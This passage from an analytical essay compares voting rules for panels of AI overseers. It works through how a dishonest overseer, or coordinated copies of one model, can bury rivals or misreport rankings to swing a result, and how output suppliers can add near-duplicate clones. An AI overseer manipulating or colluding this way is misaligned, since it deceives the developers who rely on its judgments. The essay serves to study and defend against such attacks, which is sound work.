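IRV resists burying in these examples, but an overseer can exploit it by falsely ranking its second choice first. Suppose two overseers rank three answers ABC, two rank them CBA and one ranks them BCA. IRV eliminates B, and C beats A three to two. If one of the overseers who prefer A submits BAC instead, IRV eliminates A, which now has only one first-place vote. B then beats C three to two, so the overseer gets its second choice instead of its last. The false ballot arguably improves the result here, since B is the Condorcet winner.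 This manipulation requires the overseer to know how close B is to surviving the first round.

Under a Condorcet method, an overseer that prefers B to the Condorcet winner, A, cannot make B beat A, because its honest ballot already counts for B in that contest. It can only try to create a cycle by making A lose to another answer. Suppose two overseers rank the answers ABC, and the other three rank them CAB, BCA and BAC. A beats each rival three to two. If the last overseer submits BCA instead of BAC, C beats A three to two. Under minimax, A and B then tie, because each has one defeat, by a margin of 1.

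If an odd panel submits strict rankings and A is the Condorcet winner on honest ballots, one overseer can gain at most a tie like this under minimax. Changing one ballot shifts a margin by at most 2, so A's worst defeat has a margin of at most 1, and any output the overseer prefers to A still loses to A by at least 1. With a fixed tie-break order, this manipulation succeeds if B comes before A and fails otherwise. On an even panel, the overseer gains nothing, because A can at worst tie another output head-to-head, while every output the overseer prefers to A still loses to A by at least 2.

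### What neural networks learned to exploit

Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to cast one dishonest ballot, to measure how often an overseer could find a way to exploit a voting rule. The simulated elections had 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters and three to six candidates, and all the other voters were honest.

The eight rules tested were plurality, IRV, Borda, minimax, Split Cycle, Black's rule, Nanson's rule and Stable Voting. The last five are Condorcet methods. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. Stable Voting uses pairwise margins to choose among candidates that tie under Split Cycle.

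Each network received a number for how much its voter valued each candidate, along with one of six kinds of information about the election:

| Information | What the network received |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | The number of first places for each candidate |
| Plurality ranking | The order of the candidates by first places |
| Majorities | The winner of each pairwise contest |
| Margins | The margin in each pairwise contest |
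| Order of margins | Which margins are larger, but not their sizes |
| Sincere winners | Who would win if everyone voted honestly |

The network then gave a probability to every possible ranking and submitted the most probable one. Training rewarded it for choosing a ranking that produced the best possible result for its voter. Holliday and colleagues measured success by profitability:

profitability = (expected value with the submitted ballot − expected value with the honest ballot) / (value of the best candidate − value of the worst)

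For example, suppose a voter values B at 10, A at 7 and C at 0. A ballot that changes the winner from A to B has a profitability of 0.3. If it produces a tie between A and B, with each equally likely to win, its profitability is 0.15. If it elects C, its profitability is −0.7. The average over many elections therefore counts failed attempts as well as successes.

Borda was among the easiest rules to exploit, even for networks given only the winner of each pairwise contest. Learning to exploit Stable Voting required larger networks. Black's rule was also vulnerable, apparently because it uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner.

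IRV was hard to exploit with limited information, but a manipulator that knew every ballot and always chose the best response gained more under IRV than under some of the other rules. A network given only the winner of an honest vote achieved 30–40% of this ideal manipulator's gain under IRV. The same information was almost useless against minimax and Split Cycle, where using it often left the voter worse off.

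Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall. Their advantage was clearest when voters and candidates had random positions on a two-dimensional map and voters preferred nearby candidates. In these elections, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule.

Holliday and colleagues also simulated elections in which voters' preferences were random, and others in which each ranking was a noisy copy of one shared ranking. In both, networks given the majorities could gain by manipulating any of the eight rules, though by very different amounts. The shared-ranking elections most closely resemble a panel estimating a fact. Gains there were smaller but followed roughly the same pattern, which suggests that agreement among overseers reduces the opportunities for manipulation without changing which rules are weakest.

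First-place totals helped the networks much less than majorities did. With six candidates, the totals helped them exploit plurality and perhaps, very slightly, Borda, but none of the other rules. Adding candidates increased the ideal manipulator's gain, but the networks achieved a smaller share of it. Some rules were also easier to exploit with an even number of voters. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because pairwise contests can tie when the number of voters is even.

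These networks were far simpler than a current language model, and a rule that is hard to learn to exploit may not protect a panel whose overseers can see one another's ballots. Six outputs have only 720 possible rankings, so an overseer that can run code could try them all and submit the one with the best result. IRV would then lose much of its advantage. Minimax and Split Cycle depend less on the overseer's ignorance, since even the ideal manipulator gained less under them than under IRV.

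### How often people take the opportunity

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested whether people exploit Borda when they can. They divided 144 people, almost all undergraduates, into committees of three that chose among four options for small cash payments. One member of each committee knew the others' preferences. If everyone voted honestly, this member's second choice would beat their first choice by 10 points to 9. The member could make their first choice win by ranking their second choice last and putting the option everyone liked least in second place.

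Kube and Puppe ran the experiment with two sets of payments. When informed members knew the others' preferences but not their ballots, 11% manipulated the vote with one set and 17% with the other. When they also saw the ballots, 50% and 52% of those who had an opportunity to manipulate the vote did so.

Uncertainty made burying risky because if another member had unexpectedly swapped two options, the informed member might have ended up with their third choice. About 47% of informed members who could not see the ballots instead moved their second choice to first place, apparently to make sure they got nothing worse. A successful manipulation was worth only about €1.50, so higher stakes might have led to more manipulation. Each version of the experiment included 36 informed decisions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

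In a laboratory comparison of plurality, approval and Borda, human participants voted sincerely most often under plurality and least often under Borda (Bassi 2015, *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*).

### Tests of language models

A language model may be less cautious than a student, or more inclined to follow an instruction to be honest. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models vote in a benchmark of 600 elections, divided equally among plurality, Borda, approval, IRV and Copeland. Each election has five voters and three to five options. The model receives its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break. A program tries every ballot the model could submit to check whether any would produce a better result than an honest one. In half of the elections, at least one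 would.

The benchmark uses four prompts: a request for a sincere ballot, a request to get the best result the model can, a reminder that honesty matters in collective decisions, and an instruction to act as an expert in voting theory. Comparing the responses would help separate a model's ability to manipulate from its willingness. A full run would collect 9,600 responses from four models, but the paper gives only the design and some baselines, with no results for language models.

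The main baseline is a voter that submits a random valid ballot. It finds a beneficial misreport in 22% of the elections that offer one. It also submits an insincere ballot in 93% of the elections where no misreport would help, so the benchmark measures false attempts as well as successes.

| Rule | Random ballots that succeed when manipulation is possible |
|---|---|
| Borda | 12.8% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
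| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| IRV | 29.9% |

These figures don't show that Borda is the safest rule, because the benchmark includes the same number of manipulable elections for every rule, however rarely they occur in practice. Random ballots also do well under plurality because every ranking with the right first choice has the same effect, as is often true under IRV. An overseer that can calculate which ballot will change the result does not have to find one by chance.

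Future results may also understate what models can do, because the benchmark limits each response to 256 tokens, about 200 words. A model that can reason at length or run code would be much more likely to find the right ballot.

Two related projects provide only indirect evidence. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) has small language models vote, see a poll and vote again. But under plurality, the second prompt mentions wasted votes and permits strategic voting, so a changed ballot would not show that a model had thought of the strategy itself. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies systems that use ranked preferences to match people with places such as jobs or schools. Under two of these systems, language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But one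 system that never rewards lying did not always produce more honesty than one that sometimes does. The models' honesty may therefore come more from habit than from calculation, and it might not extend to an overseer with a goal of its own.

### Means, medians and ranked ballots

Averaging numerical scores can give even a malfunctioning judge a lot of influence. Suppose five judges score an answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, so that the mean and the median are both 4. If a formatting error turns one of the 4s into 400, the mean rises to 83.2, but the median stays at 4. Adding honest judges dilutes an error of a given size, but a large enough error can still move the mean by any amount. The median stays within the range of the honest scores as long as fewer than half of the judges are faulty.

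Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted values that can move a result arbitrarily far. A single corrupted value can do this to a mean, but moving a median that far takes at least half of the values, or two judges on a panel of three.

A single judge can move the mean without limit only if the developer accepts scores outside the scale. If the developer rejects them, one judge on a panel of five using a 1-to-5 scale can move the mean by at most 0.8, which could still change a close decision. Treating unreadable replies as missing, instead of recording them as zeros, removes another common source of error.

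When judges score several qualities at once, Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' sets of scores. Taking the median of each quality separately can miss scores that are plausible individually but strange in combination, such as 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity when the other judges give about 2.5 for both.

Acharya and colleagues compared the methods on panels of three language models by replacing up to half of the scores with artificial errors. In one test, they replaced 30% of the judgments with random mixtures of the lowest and highest possible scores. The geometric median's error was 1.18, about 19% lower than the mean's 1.45. When the false scores could be far outside the scale, the mean's error was up to 540 times as large as the geometric median's, but a simple range check would catch such scores. The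 methods differed little when the false scores were zeros, which is what unreadable replies produced in practice. The geometric median is still worth using as a precaution, since it increased the error by at most 6.4% when no scores were corrupted.

Using the median score does not stop a single overseer from manipulating a panel's choice between outputs. Suppose five overseers give output A scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, and output B has a median of 3. A wins with a median of 4. If the overseer that gave A a 4 prefers B, it can lower that score to 1. A's median then falls to 2, and B wins. The median can move this far because the other four overseers disagree so much about A.

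Ranked ballots limit each overseer's influence automatically, because an overseer can't rank an output lower than last. Under Borda with m outputs, an overseer that honestly places B just above A can increase B's advantage on its ballot from 1 point to at most m−1, by ranking B first and A last. Condorcet methods impose a tighter limit, since each ballot counts as one vote in each pairwise contest, no matter how far apart it ranks the two outputs. The same limit applies to an honest overseer that has found a serious flaw in A.

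### What hiding the other ballots achieves

Kube and Puppe's results suggest that hiding ballots can greatly reduce manipulation, at least among people using Borda. A developer can hide ballots from the overseers by collecting each one separately and keeping earlier verdicts out of later prompts, while still saving every ballot for later inspection. Letting overseers discuss the outputs before voting, or vote again after seeing a provisional result, removes some of this protection. Under IRV, announcing just the provisional winner could help a dishonest overseer, as it helped Holliday and colleagues' networks.

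Hiding ballots protects less when an overseer can predict them. Language models often agree, as Kohli's nine judges did, so an overseer's own honest judgment may be a good guide to everyone else's. It could also estimate how a typical language model would rank the outputs. Predictable ballots are a particular problem for Borda, because an overseer needs only a rough idea of which output is its favourite's main rival to bury that output, whereas under IRV it may need to predict the exact order of elimination.

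Secrecy doesn't prevent malfunctions or correct a sincere preference for familiar answers, because neither depends on how other overseers vote. It also doesn't stop an overseer from always giving the lowest possible score to any output that threatens its goal.

Developers can look for burying by asking an overseer to repeat some comparisons in a fresh conversation that does not mention a vote. In the example with five overseers, the one that submitted BCDA might then rank A above D. One contradiction is weak evidence, because language models often make inconsistent choices by accident. But accidental errors should not consistently favour one side. If an overseer's contradictions nearly always hurt the strongest rival of its favourite output, developers have good reason to suspect manipulation.

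## Which rules hold up when overseers coordinate?

A group of dishonest overseers can change results that none of them could change alone. To coordinate, human voters usually have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust one another to follow it. Copies of one language model may need none of this. They have the same weights, so if they receive the same prompt, whatever reasoning leads one copy to rank a rival option dishonestly low will probably lead the others to do the same. Each copy can also predict the others' ballots by working out its own. Different models that share much of their training may coordinate in the same way, though less reliably.

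Hiding the ballots protects less against copies than against a lone manipulator, because each copy can already predict fairly well how its allies will vote.

Suppose that 11 overseers judge three answers, and five of the overseers are copies of one model:

| Number of overseers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 copies | B | A | C |
| 4 others | A | B | C |
| 2 others | C | A | B |

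A is the Condorcet winner, beating B six to five and C nine to two. The next table shows how many overseers must misreport together to get a winner they all prefer, without relying on a tie-break.

| Rule | Honest winner | Smallest successful coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B | The 2 who rank C first, by voting for A |
| Borda | A | 2 copies, by ranking A last |
| Approval, two outputs each | A | 3 copies, by approving only B |
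| Minimax, Schulze, ranked pairs | A | All 5 copies, by ranking A last |
| IRV | A | None |

Under minimax, four copies can only produce a tie between A and B. If all five rank A last, C beats A seven to four, B beats C nine to two, and A still beats B six to five. B wins because its worst defeat is the narrowest. Copies could cooperate this completely by default, which five unrelated overseers might struggle to do.

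Some plans are harder for copies to carry out because coalition members must submit different ballots. In a two-round election, for example, a coalition may need to split its votes between two candidates to keep the honest winner out of the final round. Copies with identical prompts would need something to tell them apart, such as a seat number or randomness in their replies.

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, measured how often a coalition can succeed with a simple plan in which every member puts its favourite first and the candidate who would win under honest voting last. Among the elections that a coalition could manipulate, this plan worked in nearly all under plurality or approval, 97% under Borda, 96% under minimax, and only 67% under IRV, averaged over three kinds of simulated election.

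### How often a coalition could succeed

The coalitional manipulation rate is the share of profiles in which some group of voters could misreport their preferences and get a winner that all of them prefer to the winner under honest voting. The group can be any size and knows every ballot, while everyone else votes honestly. The rate doesn't measure how often voters would find or use such an opportunity.

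De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, prefer to interpret the manipulability rate as a measure of regret, because thousands of people can rarely coordinate. Under this interpretation, the rate is how often a group of honest voters would discover after an election that they could have done better by lying. For a panel that includes several copies of one model, it is more reasonable to interpret the rate as a risk of attack.

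Most studies of coalitions simulate large electorates, but Green-Armytage also simulated elections with only nine voters. In some, every voter ranked the candidates at random. In others, voters and candidates had random positions on four issues, and voters preferred the candidates closest to them. The table gives the coalitional manipulation rates.

| Rule | 3 candidates, random rankings | 5 candidates, random rankings | 3 candidates, four issues |
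|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 13.6% | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| Minimax | 35.2% | 69.0% | 13.5% |
| Plurality | 38.9% | 76.3% | 16.0% |
| Borda | 58.6% | 90.3% | 36.9% |
| Approval | 59.9% | 86.2% | 43.1% |

In simulations with 99 voters and four issues, IRV still had a clear advantage, but every rule did worse with more candidates. The simple plan succeeded against IRV in 2% of elections with three candidates and 50% of elections with 20. Against minimax, its success rate rose from 20% to 71%.

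De Panafieu and colleagues calculate how often a coalition could manipulate the result in very large electorates with random rankings, which are a harsh test. For IRV, the rate is 17% with three candidates, 50% with five and 78.5% with eight. For minimax and Borda, it approaches 100% with only three. If overseers can hardly tell eight sampled answers apart, their rankings will be close to random, and IRV will be harder to manipulate than the other rules but still often vulnerable.

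### How much agreement each rule needs

Real overseers usually agree to some extent, and agreement makes manipulation harder. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) studies this effect with a simple model in which a single parameter, θ, measures agreement. Each voter holds a shared reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. For a panel estimating a fact, we could think of each overseer as either working out the correct order or guessing.

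Suppose there are m outputs and very many voters, and A is the first output in the reference ranking. A's share of the first places is close to θ + (1−θ)/m, since all the reference voters and about 1/m of the random voters rank it first. A wins if everyone is honest. The voters who might coordinate to elect a rival, B, are those who prefer B to A. They are at most half of the random voters, or (1−θ)/2 of the electorate.

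Under plurality, the coalition's best plan is for every member to vote for B. It succeeds if (1−θ)/2 is greater than θ + (1−θ)/m. With five outputs, this is true when θ is below 3/13, or about 23%.

Under minimax, the coalition cannot increase B's support against A, because all its members already rank B above A. It can only try to give A a worse defeat by ranking some third output, C, above A. The voters who rank A above both B and C will not join, and they make up θ + (1−θ)/3 of the electorate. The manipulation fails if this share is greater than B's support against A, which is (1−θ)/2, and this is true when θ is above 1/7. The number of outputs doesn't affect the threshold, because the calculation involves only three of them.

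Copeland needs more agreement because it ignores the size of a defeat. A must keep an outright majority against C, so θ + (1−θ)/3 must exceed 1/2, which means θ must exceed 1/4.

Of these rules, Borda needs the most agreement among voters to resist a coalition. Suppose there are five outputs, and the reference ranking puts A first and B second. Each reference voter then gives A one point more than B. Half of the random voters also prefer A to B, by two points on average. Averaged over the whole electorate, these honest ballots put A ahead by θ + (1−θ) = 1 point per voter. The other half of the random voters form the coalition. Each of them can put B four points ahead, which averages 2(1−θ) points per voter over the whole electorate. B therefore wins if θ is below 1/2. Just below that threshold, the coalition can defeat A even though almost 60% of voters rank A first.

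In 2026, Durand extended the model to all the standard rules that use rankings. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible when θ is below a rule's threshold and almost never possible when θ is above it.

| Rule | Threshold with m outputs | 5 outputs | 8 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax, Schulze, ranked pairs, Split Cycle | 1/7 | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny, Nanson | (m−2)/(4m−5) | 20% | 22% |
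| Plurality | (m−2)/(3m−2) | 23% | 27% |
| Copeland, Black | 1/4 | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | (m−2)/(m+1) | 50% | 67% |

### Why IRV's threshold is zero

Durand explains IRV's resistance using the Super Condorcet Winner. This is an output that gets more than an equal share of first places in every contest that includes it, which means more than half when there are two outputs, more than a third when there are three, and so on. An ordinary Condorcet winner only has to get more than half in each contest between two outputs.

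Suppose A is a Super Condorcet Winner and a coalition wants B to win. IRV would have to eliminate A while B remains. In that round, voters whose favourite remaining output is A prefer A to B, so they will not join the coalition. A therefore keeps all its honest votes, which are more than an equal share. The output with the fewest votes cannot have more than an equal share, so IRV cannot eliminate A, however the coalition votes.

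In the panel of 11, A has four first places, slightly more than a third. It beats B with six votes and C with nine, both more than half. A is therefore a Super Condorcet Winner, and the five copies cannot defeat it under IRV. In Durand's model, A's share among any k remaining outputs is about θ + (1−θ)/k. This is more than 1/k whenever θ is above zero, so even a slight tendency to agree protects A if the electorate is large enough.

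Green-Armytage proves a simpler condition that developers could check. If the honest Condorcet winner has more than a third of the first-place votes, IRV selects it and no coalition can change the outcome. That output cannot be eliminated while three or more outputs remain, and it wins the last round because that round is a head-to-head contest. On a panel of nine, four first-place votes are enough. The condition does not require a large electorate, but checking it requires knowing the honest ballots, so a developer could apply it only to ballots from overseers it has reason to trust.

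No such protection is possible when the dishonest overseers form a majority. If six of the 11 overseers are copies, they can elect any output under IRV by ranking it first. A majority that knows the other ballots can also choose the winner under plurality, Borda, approval and every Condorcet method.

### Tests on film ratings and election ballots

Durand looked for Super Condorcet Winners in two collections of real preferences. One has 11,215 profiles from Netflix users' film ratings. The other has 10,044 profiles from American elections, with ballots from FairVote, an organisation that promotes ranked voting. Both cover three to 11 candidates and at least 1,000 voters.

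| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner exists | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| No coalition can manipulate IRV | 95.87% | 96.30% |
| Super Condorcet Winner exists | 94.05% | 96.20% |

A Super Condorcet Winner therefore accounts for nearly all the cases in which IRV was safe. Durand made the profiles by adding small random changes to 2,243 sets of film ratings and 162 elections, which broke ties between equal ratings and filled in missing ranks. The large number of profiles is therefore slightly misleading, and the FairVote figures are much less certain than they would be if they came from 10,044 independent elections.

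The 2026 study tested the other ranked rules on the same data. Manipulation was much less common in the elections than in the Netflix film ratings, but the order of the rules was similar in both. With five candidates, that order closely matched the order of the thresholds. Minimax, Schulze and ranked pairs had manipulation rates within half a percentage point of one another. On the Netflix data, IRV's rate stayed below 12% for every number of candidates. The model's main errors were on rules that use last places or median ranks, which this table of thresholds leaves out.

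The model is crude and Durand did not fit it to the data, so it is encouraging that it predicts the order so well. But the order is more useful than the percentages, because film ratings and city elections don't show how much a panel of AI overseers would agree.

### Approval voting and its defence

Durand's thresholds do not cover approval voting, because a ranking does not determine which outputs a voter honestly approves. Green-Armytage assumed that honest voters approve every candidate they value above their own average. Under that assumption, a coalition's best plan is for every member to approve only the coalition's favourite, which takes support away from the honest winner. The plan suits copies of one model particularly well because every member submits the same ballot.

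Green-Armytage simulated elections using ratings of politicians from American surveys between 1968 and 2008. A coalition could manipulate approval voting in 58% of elections with three candidates and 86% of those with five, compared with 3% and 13% for instant-runoff voting (IRV). The comparison depends partly on how many candidates honest voters approve. If every overseer honestly approved only one output, approval voting would give the same results as plurality voting.

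*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) repeated the comparison with 126,637 three-candidate elections constructed from German surveys. Coalitions could manipulate approval in 28% of them, compared with 38% for Borda, 23% for plurality, 15% for minimax and 2% for IRV. Adding up the voters' raw scores was the most vulnerable method, at 82%. Stretching each voter's scores to cover the whole scale before adding them lowered the rate to 30%, probably because honest voters who use only the middle of a scale leave a lot of room for a coalition to exaggerate. A developer who averages overseers' scores from 1 to 5 has the same problem.

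The argument for approval voting is that strategic voting may lead to a good result if everybody does it. Suppose five of nine overseers prefer A to B and four prefer B to A. All of them honestly approve both, except for one of the five, who approves only A. A wins nine to eight. If the four approve only B, B wins eight to five. But if the five then approve only A, both sides are voting strategically and A, the Condorcet winner, wins five to four.

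Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter Coordination in Elections*, develop this argument for large elections with three candidates. They prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, approval always has an equilibrium in which that candidate wins. In an equilibrium, voters have no reason to change their ballots, given how they expect others to vote. Plurality has equilibria in which the Condorcet winner loses, because voters may abandon a good candidate whom they expect others to abandon. Under approval, voters can support both that candidate and a better-known one.

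Other equilibria exist under approval too, so the proof does not guarantee a good result. Durand and colleagues therefore simulated election campaigns in which some voters adjust their ballots after each poll. The Condorcet winner almost always won under approval but often lost under plurality. Approval also did better when a fixed share of voters never voted strategically.

This defence carries over poorly to most panels. It depends on many voters responding to one another, while the danger here is a group of dishonest overseers among honest ones. The honest overseers would vote only once, with no polls to respond to, and a developer who gave them polls would help the dishonest group too. Durand and colleagues also compared approval only with plurality and a rule in which each voter supports two of the three candidates, so their results don't show that approval would beat IRV or a Condorcet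 method.

### Adding a Condorcet check to IRV

IRV resists coalitions but can miss the Condorcet winner. A simple fix is to select the Condorcet winner if there is one and use IRV otherwise. In *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, Durand, Mathieu and Noirie prove that if no coalition can manipulate a preference profile under IRV, adding this check never makes it manipulable. Green-Armytage and colleagues independently proved the same result for strict rankings.

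The proof uses the fact that a majority that knows the other ballots can elect any output under IRV. Suppose that on some honest profile, IRV selects A and no coalition can manipulate the result. Then no majority prefers another output to A, since that majority could have elected that output. So no output other than A can be the Condorcet winner, and A still wins when we add the check for a Condorcet winner.

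Now suppose a coalition tries to elect B under the new rule. All its members already rank B above A, so lying cannot give B more votes against A. B therefore still lacks a majority against A and cannot become the Condorcet winner. So if B wins, there must be no Condorcet winner, and IRV must have selected B. But then the same ballots would have elected B under plain IRV, which contradicts the assumption that no coalition could manipulate plain IRV.

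This proof also works for plurality, Borda and approval. If overseers can rank outputs as equal, the check must require more than half of all overseers to prefer the Condorcet winner in each contest. Durand and colleagues give an example with 100 voters in which a looser check, which requires only more votes for than against, makes a safe IRV election manipulable.

Adding the check to IRV may improve its resistance to manipulation only slightly or not at all. With three candidates and strict rankings, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman prove that a coalition can manipulate IRV with the check in the same profiles as IRV without it. Both rules resisted manipulation in 98% of the German elections. With more candidates, the check can make some profiles safe, but Durand, Mathieu and Noirie's example of this has 17 candidates.

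The theorem also sets no minimum on the number of overseers a manipulation requires. In the earlier panel of nine, four overseers rank the answers ABC, three rank them CBA and two rank them BCA. Plain IRV selects C, but two of the overseers who put A first can make B the outright winner by putting B first instead. With the Condorcet check, B wins if everyone is honest. But if one of the three who prefer C submits CAB, A beats B five to four and the majorities form a cycle. The rule then falls back on IRV, which selects C.

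This profile was already manipulable without the check, but the check replaced a manipulation that needed two overseers with one that needs only one. It also let an overseer gain by burying a rival. Burying alone never helps under plain IRV, because IRV doesn't use a ballot's lower ranks until it has eliminated the outputs above them. A designer should therefore add the check to select Condorcet winners more often, without assuming that it makes the panel harder to attack in every way.

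### Why a lone manipulator favours a different ranking of the rules

Holliday and colleagues' neural networks, described in the previous section, had less success exploiting minimax and Split Cycle than IRV. The coalition studies measure different attacks, so their seemingly opposite results don't contradict this one.

The number of attackers matters most. In the panel of 11, one copy has no effect under minimax, but five change the winner. Each dishonest ballot can move a margin only slightly, so minimax protects well against one overseer but much less against a large group. Under IRV, one ballot can sometimes reverse a close elimination, which can have a large effect on the final result. But when there is a Super Condorcet Winner, no number of willing manipulators can change the result.

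A lone manipulator counts as a coalition of one, so no rule can be manipulable by one voter more often than by coalitions on the same profiles. The two sets of results are therefore consistent if IRV has few opportunities for manipulation, many requiring only one or two ballots, while minimax has more opportunities that usually require larger groups. Counting the coalition sizes for the same set of small panels would test this explanation directly, but nobody has done so.

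Coalition studies also assume that the manipulators know every ballot, while most of Holliday and colleagues' networks had only a summary. This cannot fully explain the difference in results, because a lone manipulator with full information also gained more under IRV than under minimax. The studies also used different measures. The networks' average gain depends on how much a voter values each outcome, while the coalition rate counts small and large gains equally.

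Holliday and colleagues simulated small panels, while Durand's data come from electorates of thousands. This difference in size matters less than we might expect, because in Green-Armytage's simulations with nine voters, coalitions still had far fewer opportunities to manipulate the result under IRV than under minimax. The single-voter results are more relevant to a panel of models that are unlikely to act together, but the coalition results deserve more weight if several overseers are copies of the same model.

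### What remains unknown for panels of three to twenty

Durand's thresholds describe very large electorates and are less reliable for small panels. Suppose θ is 30%, which is above every threshold for five outputs except Borda's. On a panel of nine, there is still about a 20% chance that at most one overseer holds the reference ranking because of the shared tendency. The others would rank the outputs at random, so A might not even win the honest vote.

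Durand proves that manipulation rates approach their limits exponentially fast as the electorate grows, but the proof gives no useful guarantee at this scale. For plurality with five outputs and 20 voters, its upper bound on the probability of manipulation is above 200, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Green-Armytage's nine-voter simulations are better evidence, although they cover only eight rules and omit IRV with a Condorcet check.

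Copies of an AI model also differ from the simulated coalitions. In Durand's model, voters who do not hold the reference ranking disagree with one another at random, and only about half of them prefer any particular rival to A. Five copies of an AI model would probably submit similar rankings whether they voted honestly or not. A panel could then have a large united bloc even if its other members agreed well, a situation Durand's model doesn't describe.

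None of these studies tested language models, so they cannot show whether copies would coordinate. A plan could fail because of random sampling, small differences in the prompt or a wrong guess about the honest overseers. Copies could plausibly coordinate without communicating, but developers need experiments to find out how reliably they would do so.

Developers can at least measure the opportunities for coordinated manipulation on their own panels, using saved ballots they have good reason to think are honest. If five of the overseers are copies and there are five outputs, a program can try each of the 120 possible rankings as the copies' shared ballot and check whether any produces a winner the copies prefer. Letting the copies submit different ballots raises the number of combinations to about 225 million, which is still manageable for a sample of votes. Repeating the search with two,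 three and four copies would show how many the panel can safely include under each rule.

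## What happens when candidate outputs are near-duplicates?

Outputs, like overseers, can be near-copies of each other. If a developer samples one model eight times, the panel may see six versions of one answer and two of another. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers and styles, so many samples differ only in wording, order or length. Training can narrow the range further. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that RLHF and DPO vastly overrepresent the majority's preference when raters disagree.

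Whoever supplies the outputs can also add copies on purpose. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If all of Charlotte's voters preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

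Tideman calls a group of two or more candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them or level with any of them. The group cannot include every candidate. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes two things:

- whether the winner comes from the group of clones
- which candidate wins, if the winner comes from outside the group

The rule may still choose a different clone.

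### Adding a slightly worse copy

Suppose five of nine overseers prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. The supplier of B then adds C, a slightly worse copy that every overseer ranks just below B. Five ballots now rank the answers ABC and four rank them BCA, as in the earlier example where Borda violated the majority criterion. Borda selects B by 13 points to 10 because the copy adds a point to B's score on all nine ballots, but to A's on only the five that rank A first. IRV and every Condorcet method still select A.

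More copies can overturn a larger majority. If s overseers prefer A, t prefer B and the supplier adds k copies of B, B wins under Borda when t(k+1) is greater than s. With eight copies, B wins by 73 points to 72 even if eight of the nine overseers rank A first.

The copies help B most when overseers can tell that they are worse than B. If only five of the nine overseers ranked B above C, B would score 9 points and A would still win with 10. A supplier could therefore submit its best answer along with slightly flawed copies of it.

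Plurality has the opposite fault, because near-duplicates split the vote. Suppose nine overseers judge eight solutions to a mathematics problem. Six think the answer is 12, but each votes for a different solution that reaches it. The other three think the answer is 15 and vote for the same solution, which wins by three votes to one. Under plurality, a supplier gains by submitting copies of a rival's answer instead of its own.

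### Which rules are independent of clones?

IRV is independent of clones, apart from complications with ties. When it eliminates one clone, that clone's ballots pass to another clone as long as any remain. Once only one clone is left, it has the votes it would have had if the others had never been on the ballot.

Condorcet methods protect against clones when there is a Condorcet winner outside the group of clones, because a copy loses to that winner just as the original does. In a cycle there is no such winner, and adding a copy can change the result. On the panel of nine from the first section, where A beats B, B beats C and C narrowly beats A, Copeland gives a three-way tie. If we add a copy of C just below it on every ballot, B and C each gain a win and A gains a defeat, so A drops out of the tie.

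Kemeny selects A on the original ballots by overriding C's narrow majority over A. With C and three copies of it on the ballots, selecting A would require overriding four such majorities, with margins that add up to 4. A's majority over B has a margin of only 3, so Kemeny overrides that one instead and B wins.

Minimax is independent of clones that come in pairs. At least one of the pair does not lose to the other, so that one's worst defeat is the same as it would be if the other were absent. With three clones, each can lose badly to another. This is why minimax selected D in the earlier example, even though D lost to every other answer. A, B and C were clones, and each lost to another of the three by a large margin. Without C, A would have won.

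Overseers who rank near-identical answers almost at random could produce such cycles by chance. But minimax goes wrong only if the defeats in the cycle are larger than the worst defeat of some other answer.

Schulze, ranked pairs and Split Cycle avoid this problem because the margins between clones do not affect whether a clone or another output wins. Holliday and Pacuit prove this for Split Cycle by shortening cycles. If a cycle passes through several clones and at least one other output, we can replace those clones with one clone. Every margin in the shorter cycle was already in the longer one, so its smallest margin is at least as large. Extra clones therefore can't cause Split Cycle to discard a majority it would otherwise keep.

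| Rule | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny | No |
| Minimax | Only for pairs |
| IRV, Schulze, Split Cycle | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes, with a suitable tie-break |
| Approval | Only if each overseer treats all the clones alike |

*Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) adds a tie-breaking rule to ranked pairs because the original version could fail independence of clones in a small number of cases involving ties, which are common on a small panel.

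An equal lottery between tied outputs can also reward copying. If A ties with B and two copies of B, then B or one of its copies wins three times in four instead of one in two. Tideman suggests drawing one ballot at random and selecting the tied output ranked highest on it, which keeps the combined chance of B and its copies the same however many copies there are.

### Approval with a fixed or a relative standard

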